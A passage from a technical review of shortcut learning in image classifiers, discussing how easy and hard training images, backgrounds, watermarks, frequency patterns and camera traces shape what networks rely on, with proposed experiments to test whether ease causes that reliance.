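If easy images were the main source of shortcuts, removing them should make a network rely less on shortcuts. Mulchandani and Kim tried this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained a network to classify the person as male or female on a training set in which 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. The network did badly on women with glasses.

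Removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses improved this a lot, while removing up to 97% of them, starting with the easiest images, did not. Apparently a few dozen or a few hundred hard images can matter more than far more easy ones.

Their earlier test, in which they added a line to 100 CIFAR-10 images, suggests why. Cross-entropy changes an image's logits in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Suppose $p$ is 0.99 for each of 100 easy images and 0.3 for each of 100 hard ones. The easy images then contribute a total of 1 to the gradient for the line, and the hard images contribute 70.

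The timing of the network's reliance on the line also fits this explanation. When the line was in the easiest images, the network relied on it in the first epochs, then mostly stopped in the second half of training. At the start, $p$ is low even for easy images, so the line is useful whichever images contain it. The network can later stop relying on the line without unlearning it, because the objects' contribution to the logits only has to outgrow the line's. When the line was in the hardest images, the network kept relying on it. For images of intermediate difficulty, reliance rose more than proportionally with difficulty.

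### Ease of the image and ease of the object

Dagaev and colleagues reduced reliance on shortcuts by giving less weight to easy images, and Mulchandani and Kim did so by removing hard ones. These findings do not conflict, because Mulchandani and Kim measured how hard the CIFAR-10 objects were before adding the line, while Dagaev and colleagues used a weak network to measure how easy the whole image was, including its shortcut. A blurred frog is hard to recognize, but an image of one with a red line in the corner may be very easy to classify.

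| Object | Spurious feature that matches the label | Ease of the whole image | Probable effect on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | None | Easy | None |
| Clear | Present | Easy | Teaches it a little |
| Hard | Present and strong | Easy | Teaches it a lot |
| Hard | Present but weak | Often hard | Teaches it |
| Hard | None, or one that misleads | Hard | Works against it, or none |

Mulchandani and Kim checked how the strength of the spurious feature changes the ranking. When the feature was much stronger than the object, nearly all the images that contained it fell in the easier half of the training set, but when it was only slightly stronger, they were spread evenly from easy to hard. The network relied on the feature in both cases, though more when it was much stronger. The network then misclassified 58.0% of the relevant test images, compared with 13.8% when the feature was only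 slightly stronger.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for when whole-image ease mainly reflects the spurious feature. They analyse a simplified model of a very wide network with two classes. Let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the spurious and intended features, and let $\alpha$ be the fraction of training images in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. The condition is

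$$\beta^s (2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

If it holds, for some time early in training the expected loss is below $\ln 2$ on every image where the spurious feature agrees with the label and above $\ln 2$ on every image where it disagrees, however clear the object is. The spurious feature has to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the intended one when $\alpha = 0.95$, but five times as strong when $\alpha = 0.6$.

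The findings are compatible, but the two remedies are not interchangeable. If the spurious feature is strong, the hardest images are mostly those without it, and removing them would remove the counterexamples. Mulchandani and Kim therefore identify the images that contain the feature and, from those, remove only the ones with the hardest objects. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.8% to 90.9%. If the spurious feature is weak, a weak network would probably not single out the images that contain it, so reducing the weight of easy images should help little.

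Fazla and Hashemi try to avoid this problem by giving each image two scores, one for the spurious feature and one for the intended feature. They first train a network that repeatedly gives more weight to the images it already classifies well. Its weights for the next epoch are

$$\lambda_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\ell_i}{\text{median loss}}\right)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on image $i$. This strengthens whatever the network learned first, which they assume is the spurious feature. They then freeze this network and train another one, adding the logarithm of the first network's output probabilities to the new network's logits. What the frozen network already explains produces little gradient, so the new network has to learn something else. Each network's average loss on an image over training is the image's score for the corresponding feature. (The method is "memorisation-guided" because this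 average stands in for a more expensive measure of how far a network has to memorise an image.)

To choose a small training set, they first take images with a high spurious score, meaning the spurious feature is absent or misleading. They fill the remaining places from the other images, preferring those with easy objects, or a range of difficulties if the set is very small. They most want to avoid images with an easy cue and a hard object.

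They compared this with choosing images by a single score. The table shows accuracy on the worst group after ordinary training on 10% of the images. The spurious feature is colour in the coloured-digits dataset and background in the other three.

| Training images | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10% by EL2N | 39.9% | 0.0% | 53.5% | 35.6% |
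| Random 10% | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Hardest 10% by EL2N | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| 10% chosen with two scores | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |
| All images | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |

On all four datasets, training on the easiest images gave lower accuracy on the worst group than training on random ones. This is the best evidence here for the claim about examples. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group fell by 22 points while average accuracy fell by less than 3, so the harm was uneven across groups. But this probably happens because the easiest images leave out the counterexamples. The easy Waterbirds images include hardly any waterbirds on land, so training on them does little to correct a network's reliance on the background.

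Selecting the hardest images worked better than selecting random ones on two datasets and much worse on the other two, where average accuracy also dropped sharply. Dharmasiri and colleagues similarly concluded that selecting difficult images can weaken the association between the spurious feature and the label without reliably making the network robust.

Hard images can be bad for training for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, such as wrong labels. *Data Pruning* (2026) found that when many labels were wrong, using two standard difficulty scores to choose which images to remove made performance collapse, probably because mislabelled images look hard and so stayed in the training set. When most of a dataset was removed, random selection worked better than any of the difficulty scores, which suggests that a very small training set needs both easy and hard images.

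### Stacking images from one dataset

A more direct test of how networks use easy images would adapt the stacked-image design. Each stack would contain several different images of the same class from one dataset, such as four CIFAR-10 frogs, instead of a digit and a photograph. A separate network, trained on single images, would rank the images in each stack by ease. After training the main network on the stacks, the experimenter would replace only the easiest image in each test stack with one from another class, and then, in a separate trial, only the hardest. If the network classifies by the easiest image, replacing that image should change its answer, but replacing the hardest should not.

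The order of the images within a stack has to be random, or the network could learn that the top image is the most useful. The replacement should be about as easy as the image it replaces. The ranking has to come from a different network, to avoid the circularity problem.

There seems to be no published version of this test. Chen and colleagues' StackMix is similar in form, but it stacks photographs without ranking them by how easy they are to classify.

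The most closely related setting is multiple instance learning, in which a network receives a bag of images with one label for the whole bag. In pathology, for example, a bag may hold thousands of small patches from one tissue slide, and the label is positive if at least one patch shows cancer. *Rethinking Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) describes a failure much like the one this test checks for. If the positive bags in training contain both easy and hard positive images, the network tends to learn only the easy ones and then fails on bags whose positive images are all hard. *Rethinking Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Classification* (2023) likewise argues that training on bag labels makes a network "lazy" about finding difficult positives.

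Many of these networks compute a weight for each image, called attention, and use the weights to combine the images. *Attention-Challenging Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Classification* (2023) found that a tiny number of images receive most of the attention. It randomly hides some of those images during training so that the rest count for more. *Multiple Instance Learning Framework with Masked Hard Instance Mining* (2025) uses a separate teacher network to find the easy images and hide them.

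Bags differ from same-class stacks in how many of their images are relevant to the label. One clear cancer patch is enough to make a slide positive, so a network can correctly rely on the easiest positive patch when there is one. Most of the other patches provide no information about the label. In a stack of four frogs, every image indicates the class, so a network that uses only one ignores relevant evidence.

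### How much the easy images leave to learn

The earlier calculation for digits mixed with patterns also shows why a network might never learn the hard images in such stacks. Suppose again that the network always classifies the easy 90% of images correctly and guesses among ten classes on the rest. If the experimenter picks the $n$ images in a stack independently from one class, the network has to guess only when all of them are hard. Its overall accuracy is therefore $1 - 0.9 \times 0.1^n$, and its average loss is $0.1^n \ln 10$.

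| Images in the stack | Accuracy from easy images alone | Remaining loss | Hard images with no easy image beside them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 0.23 | 100% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 0.023 | 10% |
| 3 | 99.91% | 0.0023 | 1% |
| 4 | 99.991% | 0.00023 | 0.1% |

With three images, the loss is already below 0.01, the level at which Shah and colleagues stopped training. If CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were divided into stacks of four, only about one of the 12,500 stacks would contain only hard images, and the network could easily memorise that stack. With stacks of two, about 250 would contain only hard images.

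The calculation assumes that the network is uncertain about hard images, so they don't override an easy one. If it were confidently wrong about them, extra images would help less. The calculation also assumes that every class has the same share of hard images, but Meding and colleagues found that some ImageNet classes are particularly easy or hard. If half the classes had 20% hard images and the other half had none, 2% of two-image stacks would be entirely hard instead of 1%.

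The network may neglect hard images less than it neglects the photographs stacked with digits, because filters learned from an easy frog should help with a hard frog, while filters that detect a zero are not much use for recognizing an automobile. The network could therefore get better at hard images without receiving much gradient from them.

### Following the easiest image or adding up the evidence

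Replacing one image at a time could give a misleading result, for the same reason that accuracy was misleading in the test on digits and photographs. For example, a network might classify a stack of images as A or B by adding up the evidence from every image. An easy image adds 4 to the logit in favour of its class, and a hard image adds 1. Alone, an easy image would give its class a probability of about 98%, and a hard image about 73%.

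In a stack with one easy and one hard image of class A, the logit is $4 + 1 = 5$ in favour of A. Replacing the easy image with an easy image of class B makes the logit $1 - 4 = -3$, which changes the answer to B. Replacing the hard image with a hard image of class B makes it $4 - 1 = 3$, so the answer is still A. A network that used only the easiest image would give the same two answers. But adding log-odds is the best way to combine independent evidence, so following the easiest image in this test doesn't show that the network has a bias.

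The logits would reveal a difference. Replacing the hard image lowers the logit from 5 to 3 in the network that adds evidence, and leaves it at 4 in the network that uses only the easiest image. A clearer test would use a stack in which the hard images together outweigh the easy one. If the easy image contributes $E$ and each of $m$ hard images contributes $h$, this requires

$$m h > E$$

With the numbers above, five hard images are enough. Stacks of six images could also identify a network that has never learned the hard images at all:

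| Test stack | Uses only the easiest image | Adds all the evidence | Never learned hard images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One easy B, five hard A | B | A | B |
| Six hard A | A | A | Guesses |

The experimenter would estimate $E$ and $h$ with a network trained on single images, then use them to predict the answer for each stack. The difference between the main network's answers and these predictions would measure the network's excess reliance on the easiest image. Hermann and colleagues similarly compared networks with the best possible classifier. Stacks of six hard images would almost never occur in training, so the experimenter would also need to train a control network on only such stacks to show that the task is learnable.

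A network that always relied on the easiest image in a stack would not necessarily be using a shortcut, since it may recognize the easiest frog by its shape. To test for shortcuts, the experimenter could add a coloured line to one image in each training stack, an easy image in one version and a hard image in the other, and then test the network on stacks with the line in the wrong class. Mulchandani and Kim's results suggest that when images appear singly, the network would learn more from a line in a hard image. In a stack, though, the easy images beside it might already have removed most of the loss, so the network might learn little about the line in either version.

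## What stacked images can and cannot show about ordinary photographs

Stacked images make it easy to see which component a network uses because they have at least five properties that ordinary photographs usually lack. The table shows how each property probably affects the results.

| Property of a stack | Ordinary photographs | Probable effect on the stack results |
|---|---|---|
| The parts are separate and stay in fixed places | Object, texture and background overlap or touch | Exaggerates neglect of the harder part |
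| Each part matches the label perfectly, or nearly so | Most cues are right only some of the time | Exaggerates neglect |
| One part is much easier than the other | The difference in ease is usually unknown and may be small | Exaggerates how consistently one part wins |
| There are two classes, or ten at most | There may be a thousand | Exaggerates neglect, since one cue rarely settles the label |
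| Training starts from random weights | Networks often start with features from earlier training | Usually exaggerates neglect, though earlier training can also bring in shortcuts |

The perfect match between digit and label probably matters most, since networks often learned the harder half once the digit was sometimes wrong. The number of classes matters for a similar reason. A perfectly reliable cue with two values settles a two-class task, but with 1,000 equally common classes it only lowers the loss from $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ to $\ln 500 \approx 6.2$, leaving about nine-tenths of the loss for other features to remove.

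Overlap matters because filters that respond to an animal's fur may also help a network find the animal's outline. Separate parts also make the measurement cleaner, because cutting an animal out of a photograph leaves rough edges and traces of the old background. These flaws add to the extrapolation problem that mismatched stacks already have.

Stacked images probably exaggerate how completely one cue takes over, but they may understate how many cues a network could use as shortcuts. A two-part stack has a single easy cue, while a photograph can have many, including some that nobody has thought to test.

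### Preferences and shortcuts

Stacked images also have no intended component until someone chooses one. When each image combines a vehicle and a digit, nothing in the images or their labels makes either one the main subject.

Reading the digit is therefore a preference, which becomes a shortcut if someone wants to use the network to sort vehicles. If the network were meant to read digits next to distracting pictures, reading the digit would be correct and using the photograph would be the shortcut.

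*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper about robots that follow instructions given in words, builds this dependence into its definition of a shortcut. Let $T$ be the task in the instruction, $U$ the visual information needed to carry it out, $Z$ an irrelevant visual cue and $A$ the robot's action. In training, the cue and the task go together, so their mutual information is positive:

$$I_{\text{train}}(T; Z) > 0$$

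The intended policy uses $\pi(A \mid U, T)$ to choose actions, while the shortcut policy uses $\pi(A \mid U, Z)$. Mutual information is symmetric, so the statistical condition would still hold if $T$ and $Z$ changed places. Which policy is the shortcut depends only on which variable is called the task.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make the related point that two features that reduce the loss equally are equally good choices as far as training is concerned. This is true of the loss, which a network can reduce equally well using either half of a stacked image, but the training process still favours the digit.

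To add the missing purpose, Fel and colleagues penalise reliance on a feature that a person has marked as unwanted. The training objective becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{R}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\nu(z, v)^2\right]$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the ordinary loss, $z$ is the network's internal activity, $v$ is the direction in that activity that represents the unwanted feature, and $\nu$ measures how strongly the output responds to changes in that direction. The penalty allows the network to represent the feature as long as the output doesn't depend on it.

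DINOv2, a large image encoder trained without labels, was tested on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the type of bird. Accuracy on the worst group reached its upper limit in three training regimes. The network could not have learned to prefer the bird from these images alone, because the background predicted every label just as well.

### Three claims about a cue

Papers on photographs often conflate three claims: that a network uses a cue, that the cue is easier than the intended feature, and that the network uses the cue *because* it is easier.

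An experimenter can show that a network uses a cue by changing the cue and checking whether the output changes. Showing that the cue is easier than the intended feature requires measuring how hard each is to learn on its own. Both results together still don't establish that the network uses the cue because it is easier, since the network might use it for another reason, such as the extra information it provides about the label. Testing that causal claim requires changing how easy the cue is to learn while keeping it equally predictive of the label.

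### An easy pattern in part of the picture

In *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images reveal intrinsic limitations*, Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) used artificial images in which the difference in ease could be large or small and the easy pattern could fill only part of the picture. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that changes in steps. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its neighbours. Placing the successive rows under one another produces an image with a characteristic texture. The network had to distinguish these images from copies with shuffled pixels.

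Lei and colleagues measured the difficulty of a rule by its latent space entropy,

$$S = (1 + k)\ln n_s$$

where $k$ is the number of neighbours that influence a cell and $n_s$ is the number of values a cell can take. The simplest rules they used have two neighbours and two values, so $S \approx 2.08$. Convolutional networks learned these rules almost perfectly, but started to fail as $S$ approached 10. This gives a measure of ease that does not depend on training with competing patterns.

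In another experiment, each image contained two patterns side by side, split 50:50 or 80:20, and both indicated the label. Accuracy mostly matched what would be expected from the easier pattern alone, regardless of its position or share of the image. When the two patterns were about equally difficult, the networks did worse than expected from the easier one, perhaps partly because each pattern had less space. In a separate test, shrinking the patterned area hardly affected accuracy on easy rules but steadily reduced it on harder ones.

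The results show that the networks used the pattern known in advance to be easier. Lei and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning is an inherent trait of convolutional networks, but the experiment is weaker evidence that networks ignore a harder pattern they could have learned. The entropies they list for the 18 pairs imply that the harder rule always had $S$ of at least 9.89, about where the networks began to fail even without an easier pattern in the image. Accuracy on complete images also doesn't measure how much the networks used each side. A better test would pair two rules that the networks can comfortably learn, such as $S = 3.5$ and $S = 7$, and then randomise one side at a time.

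Lei and colleagues also caution that cellular automata may not capture the variety in real photographs, and they did not test vision transformers.

### Backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) ran a version of the randomisation test on ImageNet photographs. They grouped some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds.

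Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40% to 50% of the original test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Backgrounds therefore carry a lot of information about the class, but this result doesn't show whether a network uses that information when the object is also visible.

To measure how much networks use backgrounds, Xiao and colleagues compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from random classes. Because both sets contain pasted objects, editing should affect them about equally. Accuracy was 13 to 22 percentage points lower with random backgrounds for networks trained on the nine classes, and 6 to 14 points lower for networks trained on all of ImageNet.

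A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% on objects with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% on objects with random backgrounds. The same-class images are an important control for editing, because only 6 of the roughly 20 points lost between the original photographs and the random backgrounds were due to the background's class.

In the paper, 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. This is a worst-case figure and does not show much about the effect of a typical background. If 3,600 backgrounds were tried on each object, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of working, at least one would work for about 97% of objects. The actual backgrounds varied widely. The most effective insect backgrounds made the network classify up to 52% of other objects as insects, while most backgrounds had this effect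 much less often.

Xiao and colleagues report that networks needed the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. However, they estimated what a network would answer from the object alone by placing the object on a random background. Networks might have recognized some of these objects on a neutral background, so "needed" is probably too strong.

A network trained on images with random backgrounds scored 17.3 points higher on such images than the network trained on the originals, so networks could learn more about the objects than they normally did. This comparison plays the same role as the photographs-only control in the stack experiments.

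Xiao and colleagues also found that neither more classes nor more data did much to reduce networks' reliance on the backgrounds of photographs. Dividing the nine classes into 144 reduced the background gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3, and increasing the training data 16-fold hardly changed it. They could not explain why networks trained on the full ImageNet relied on backgrounds less.

The experiments show that networks use the background, but not that the background is easier to learn than the object. A background-only network's lower accuracy could mean that the background reveals little about the class, that it is hard to learn, or both. Xiao and colleagues also point out that some use of the background is reasonable, because it can help when the object is blurred or distorted.

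### Watermarks

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found a more accidental cue in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the carton photographs in the validation set do. A ResNet-50 classified 48% of those validation photographs correctly, compared with 76% of images overall.

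To test whether networks used the watermark, Li and colleagues added a similar one to every validation image, creating a test set called ImageNet-W. Accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average, and by 26.7 points for a ResNet-50, but accuracy on cartons rose. The table shows some of the models, including CLIP, which learns from images and their captions.

| Model | Training data | Accuracy without watermark | Change with watermark | Change on cartons |
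|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 points | +40 points |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | Images with captions | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | 2 billion images with captions | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 |

The rise on cartons is the best evidence that networks use the watermark. Lettering across a box should make the box harder to see, so if accuracy improves, the lettering itself must be pushing the network towards "carton". (ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a rise of 12 points means six more cartons.)

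The overall fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because a watermark can also cause errors by covering the object. For the first CLIP model in the table, accuracy fell by 4.4 points while the average probability given to "carton" rose by only 0.01 points, so very little of the fall can come from mistaking other things for cartons. For the ResNet-50, the carton probability rose by 7.56 points, so the shortcut accounts for more of the fall.

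The average fall also depends heavily on which models it includes. Seven are versions of the ResNet-50, and these had some of the largest falls. The ViT-B/32 had the same training set as the ResNet-50 and about the same ordinary accuracy, but lost only a third as much, so extra training data is not the only reason other models did better. None of the models was completely insensitive to the watermark. Carton photographs in LAION, one of the collections used to train CLIP models, also contain watermarks, so a huge training set can include the same shortcut.

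Li and colleagues are mainly concerned that suppressing one cue can increase reliance on another. For example, training a ResNet-50 on images with altered textures raised the carton effect from 40 to 52 points. A network that stops using one easy cue may not start using the object, because a photograph may contain several other cues.

ImageNet-W shows that networks use the watermark. A block of lettering in the middle of an image is probably easier to learn than the varied appearance of cardboard boxes, but Li and colleagues did not measure this. They also did not compare easier and harder watermarks that were equally reliable in training.

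### Patterns of frequencies

Some cues are hard for people to notice. An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, each with its own frequency and direction. Coarse waves capture broad changes in brightness, and fine ones capture edges and detail. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched for small sets of these frequencies that are enough for a trained network to recognize a class.

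The search starts with large blocks of frequencies. It tries many random combinations, each keeping 60% of the blocks, and retains those that give the lowest loss for the class. It then divides the retained blocks into smaller ones and repeats the process. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies are left, since $0.6^6 \approx 0.047$. If the network still recognizes enough images of the class from these frequencies alone, Wang and colleagues count the class as having a frequency shortcut.

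They found such classes for both convolutional networks and transformers. In the most extreme case, a ResNet-18 recognized 66% of ordinary images of window screens but 94% of the filtered ones. Both percentages are for images of window screens only. A filter that leaves a fine grid might make almost anything look like a window screen, so it would be useful to know how often the network also gives this label to filtered images of other classes.

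Networks generally did better on classes with frequency shortcuts than on other classes when the test images were new photographs, or photographs with added noise or blur. Most of the frequency patterns correspond to textures, which these images largely preserve. The networks did worse on the shortcut classes than on the others when tested on paintings, cartoons and images of toys, and about equally well on both groups when tested on sketches.

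A network with more frequency shortcuts was not necessarily less robust. CCT, a transformer, had the most frequency shortcuts of any network tested. It was about as accurate as a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet images (80.6% for CCT and 80.1% for the ResNet-50), but it scored 57.7% on corrupted images, compared with 48.9% for the ResNet-50.

If a shortcut is defined as a feature that fails when conditions change, the same texture can be a shortcut for recognizing paintings and a useful feature for recognizing noisy photographs. The filtering test also measures only whether a few frequencies are enough to classify an image. The network may not depend on them when it sees the whole image, though the poor results on paintings suggest that it often does. Wang and colleagues call the patterns easy to learn, but they have no separate measure of ease because they find the patterns by searching trained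 networks. These results are fairly good evidence that networks use the patterns, but not that they use them because they are easier.

### Traces of the camera

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and compression leave in an image's pixels. These traces can indicate what a photograph shows because people photograph different things in different ways. In the large LAION collection, for instance, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

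In ImageNet, JPEG compression settings are only weakly associated with class. Stojnić and colleagues measured the association with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two properties are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. It was 0.047 in the standard ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to traces of compression than those trained on the standard one, but the two groups also differed in other ways.

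To test the effect of the association, they recompressed ImageNet with 22 JPEG settings and assigned one setting to each class. Each training image received its class's setting with a chosen probability and a random setting otherwise. They then tested whether the settings could interfere with classification, using a simple classifier that compared the network's internal features for each test image with those for labelled images. In one condition, labelled images of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test image, and those of other classes had a different one. The other condition reversed this. A large difference in accuracy between the two conditions means that the setting strongly affects which images have similar features in the network.

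This difference grew with the strength of the association in training. Strong associations also reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, while accuracy rose on test images compressed in the same class-dependent way. The JPEG setting alone could not identify the class, because with 1,000 classes and 22 settings, each setting fits about 45 classes. The compression trace only narrows the choice, as the digit did in Du's experiment.

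Networks trained with a strong JPEG association also became better at encoding other traces, such as image resizing and camera make, although nobody had strengthened those associations. In ordinary training, the JPEG setting was easy to read from the early layers but harder to read from the deeper ones. With a strong association, it became easier to read in the deeper layers.

In a second experiment, Stojnić and colleagues used real camera settings. They selected three sets of 6.4 million captioned images from LAION, in which the association between camera settings and subject was 0.396, 0.255 or 0.166. The network trained on the strongest association was consistently more distracted by the camera than the one trained on the natural level, and weakening the association tended to reduce the distraction.

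This is the strongest causal evidence from the four studies of photographs. The experiments changed how well the traces predicted the subject while keeping them equally easy to detect, so they show that networks use camera traces because the traces predict the label. Stojnić and colleagues also suggest that training favours the traces because they are simpler than the objects, but they cite the earlier work on simplicity bias instead of testing this.

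### Changing ease without changing predictivity

The missing experiment would reverse this design. Let $R(\rho, e)$ be a network's reliance on a cue with predictivity $\rho$ and ease $e$. Stojnić and colleagues changed $\rho$ while $e$ stayed the same. To show that a network uses a cue because it is easier, an experimenter has to show that

$$R(\rho, e_{\text{easier}}) > R(\rho, e_{\text{harder}})$$

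with the intended feature unchanged. Scimeca and colleagues' test on faces made several cues equally predictive, but compared different cues instead of making one cue easier or harder.

Hermann and colleagues came closest to the missing experiment in 2023, using photographs of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. They first kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, a ResNet-18 made many more errors on birds with the wrong background. The best possible classifier was much less sensitive to the change, so predictivity alone did not explain the network's reliance on the background.

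The researchers next altered the backgrounds without changing how often each type of background appeared with each type of bird. They removed patches, converted the background to grey, blurred out fine detail or added noise. In another version, they enlarged the bird. They did at least 500 training runs for each type of change. The networks classified more birds correctly when the background was smaller, grey, noisy or less detailed.

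These results support the causal claim, but the alterations may have changed more than ease. If heavy noise makes some lakes look like fields, the background's *category* still matches the label as often as before, but the pixels are a less reliable guide to that category. The network might use the background less because it contains less information. Enlarging the bird also makes the bird easier to see. Converting the background to grey probably comes closest to changing only ease, since people can still tell most lakes from forests without colour, though a network might do this less well.

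A stricter test would control for this by using two versions of the backgrounds. Networks trained on the backgrounds alone, without birds, should reach the same final accuracy on both versions but need more training examples for one. Marty and colleagues' learning curves could measure this difference in ease. The experimenter would then add identical birds to both versions, train new networks, and swap the backgrounds at test time. If the networks relied more on the version that took fewer examples to learn, ease would be the most likely reason.

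In Park and colleagues' experiments, degrading a cue did much less to protect networks from relying on it than breaking its link with the label did. Changing how easy a cue is may therefore have a smaller effect than changing how well it predicts the label, and a test of the causal claim should be large enough to detect that smaller effect.

### Tests on large pretrained models

Many current image systems add a small classifier to a large network that someone else has already trained. Hermann and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, keeping its features fixed and training only a new last layer on the bird images. Altering the backgrounds still affected how much the classifier relied on them, though the ImageNet training helped it use the bird. In this set-up, "easy" refers to how easily the last layer can use a feature that already exists, which need not match how easily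 a new network would learn that feature from pixels.

The 2026 studies confirm that shortcuts persist in much larger models, though not equally in all of them. Stojnić and colleagues found traces of image processing in the features of CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. The DINO models, which learn without labels or captions, were less sensitive to these traces than the others but still affected. Adding a single layer trained to hide the JPEG setting made all of these models less sensitive to camera traces. The layer also often improved accuracy on corrupted images, artworks and sketches, particularly for the most sensitive models, but it sometimes reduced accuracy for less sensitive ones such as DINOv2.

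*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tests a much larger set of 194 models that connect images with text, from 16 families, for reliance on cues such as backgrounds, accompanying objects and demographic attributes. As its title indicates, making the models larger did not solve the problem. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) looks at models that give written answers to questions about images. It argues that many evaluations report only an overall score, so they can't show whether an answer came from the object or from its usual surroundings.

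There seems to be no published test on a large pretrained model that makes a cue easier or harder to learn while keeping the information it provides the same. Running one on the original training of a model like CLIP would be difficult, because it would require altering millions of images and training the model at least twice. The three LAION subsets suggest a more practical approach. An experimenter could add an artificial cue, in an easy or a hard form, to a few million captioned photographs and train smaller models on them from scratch. The two forms would be matched so that a model could learn to identify the subject equally accurately from either one alone.
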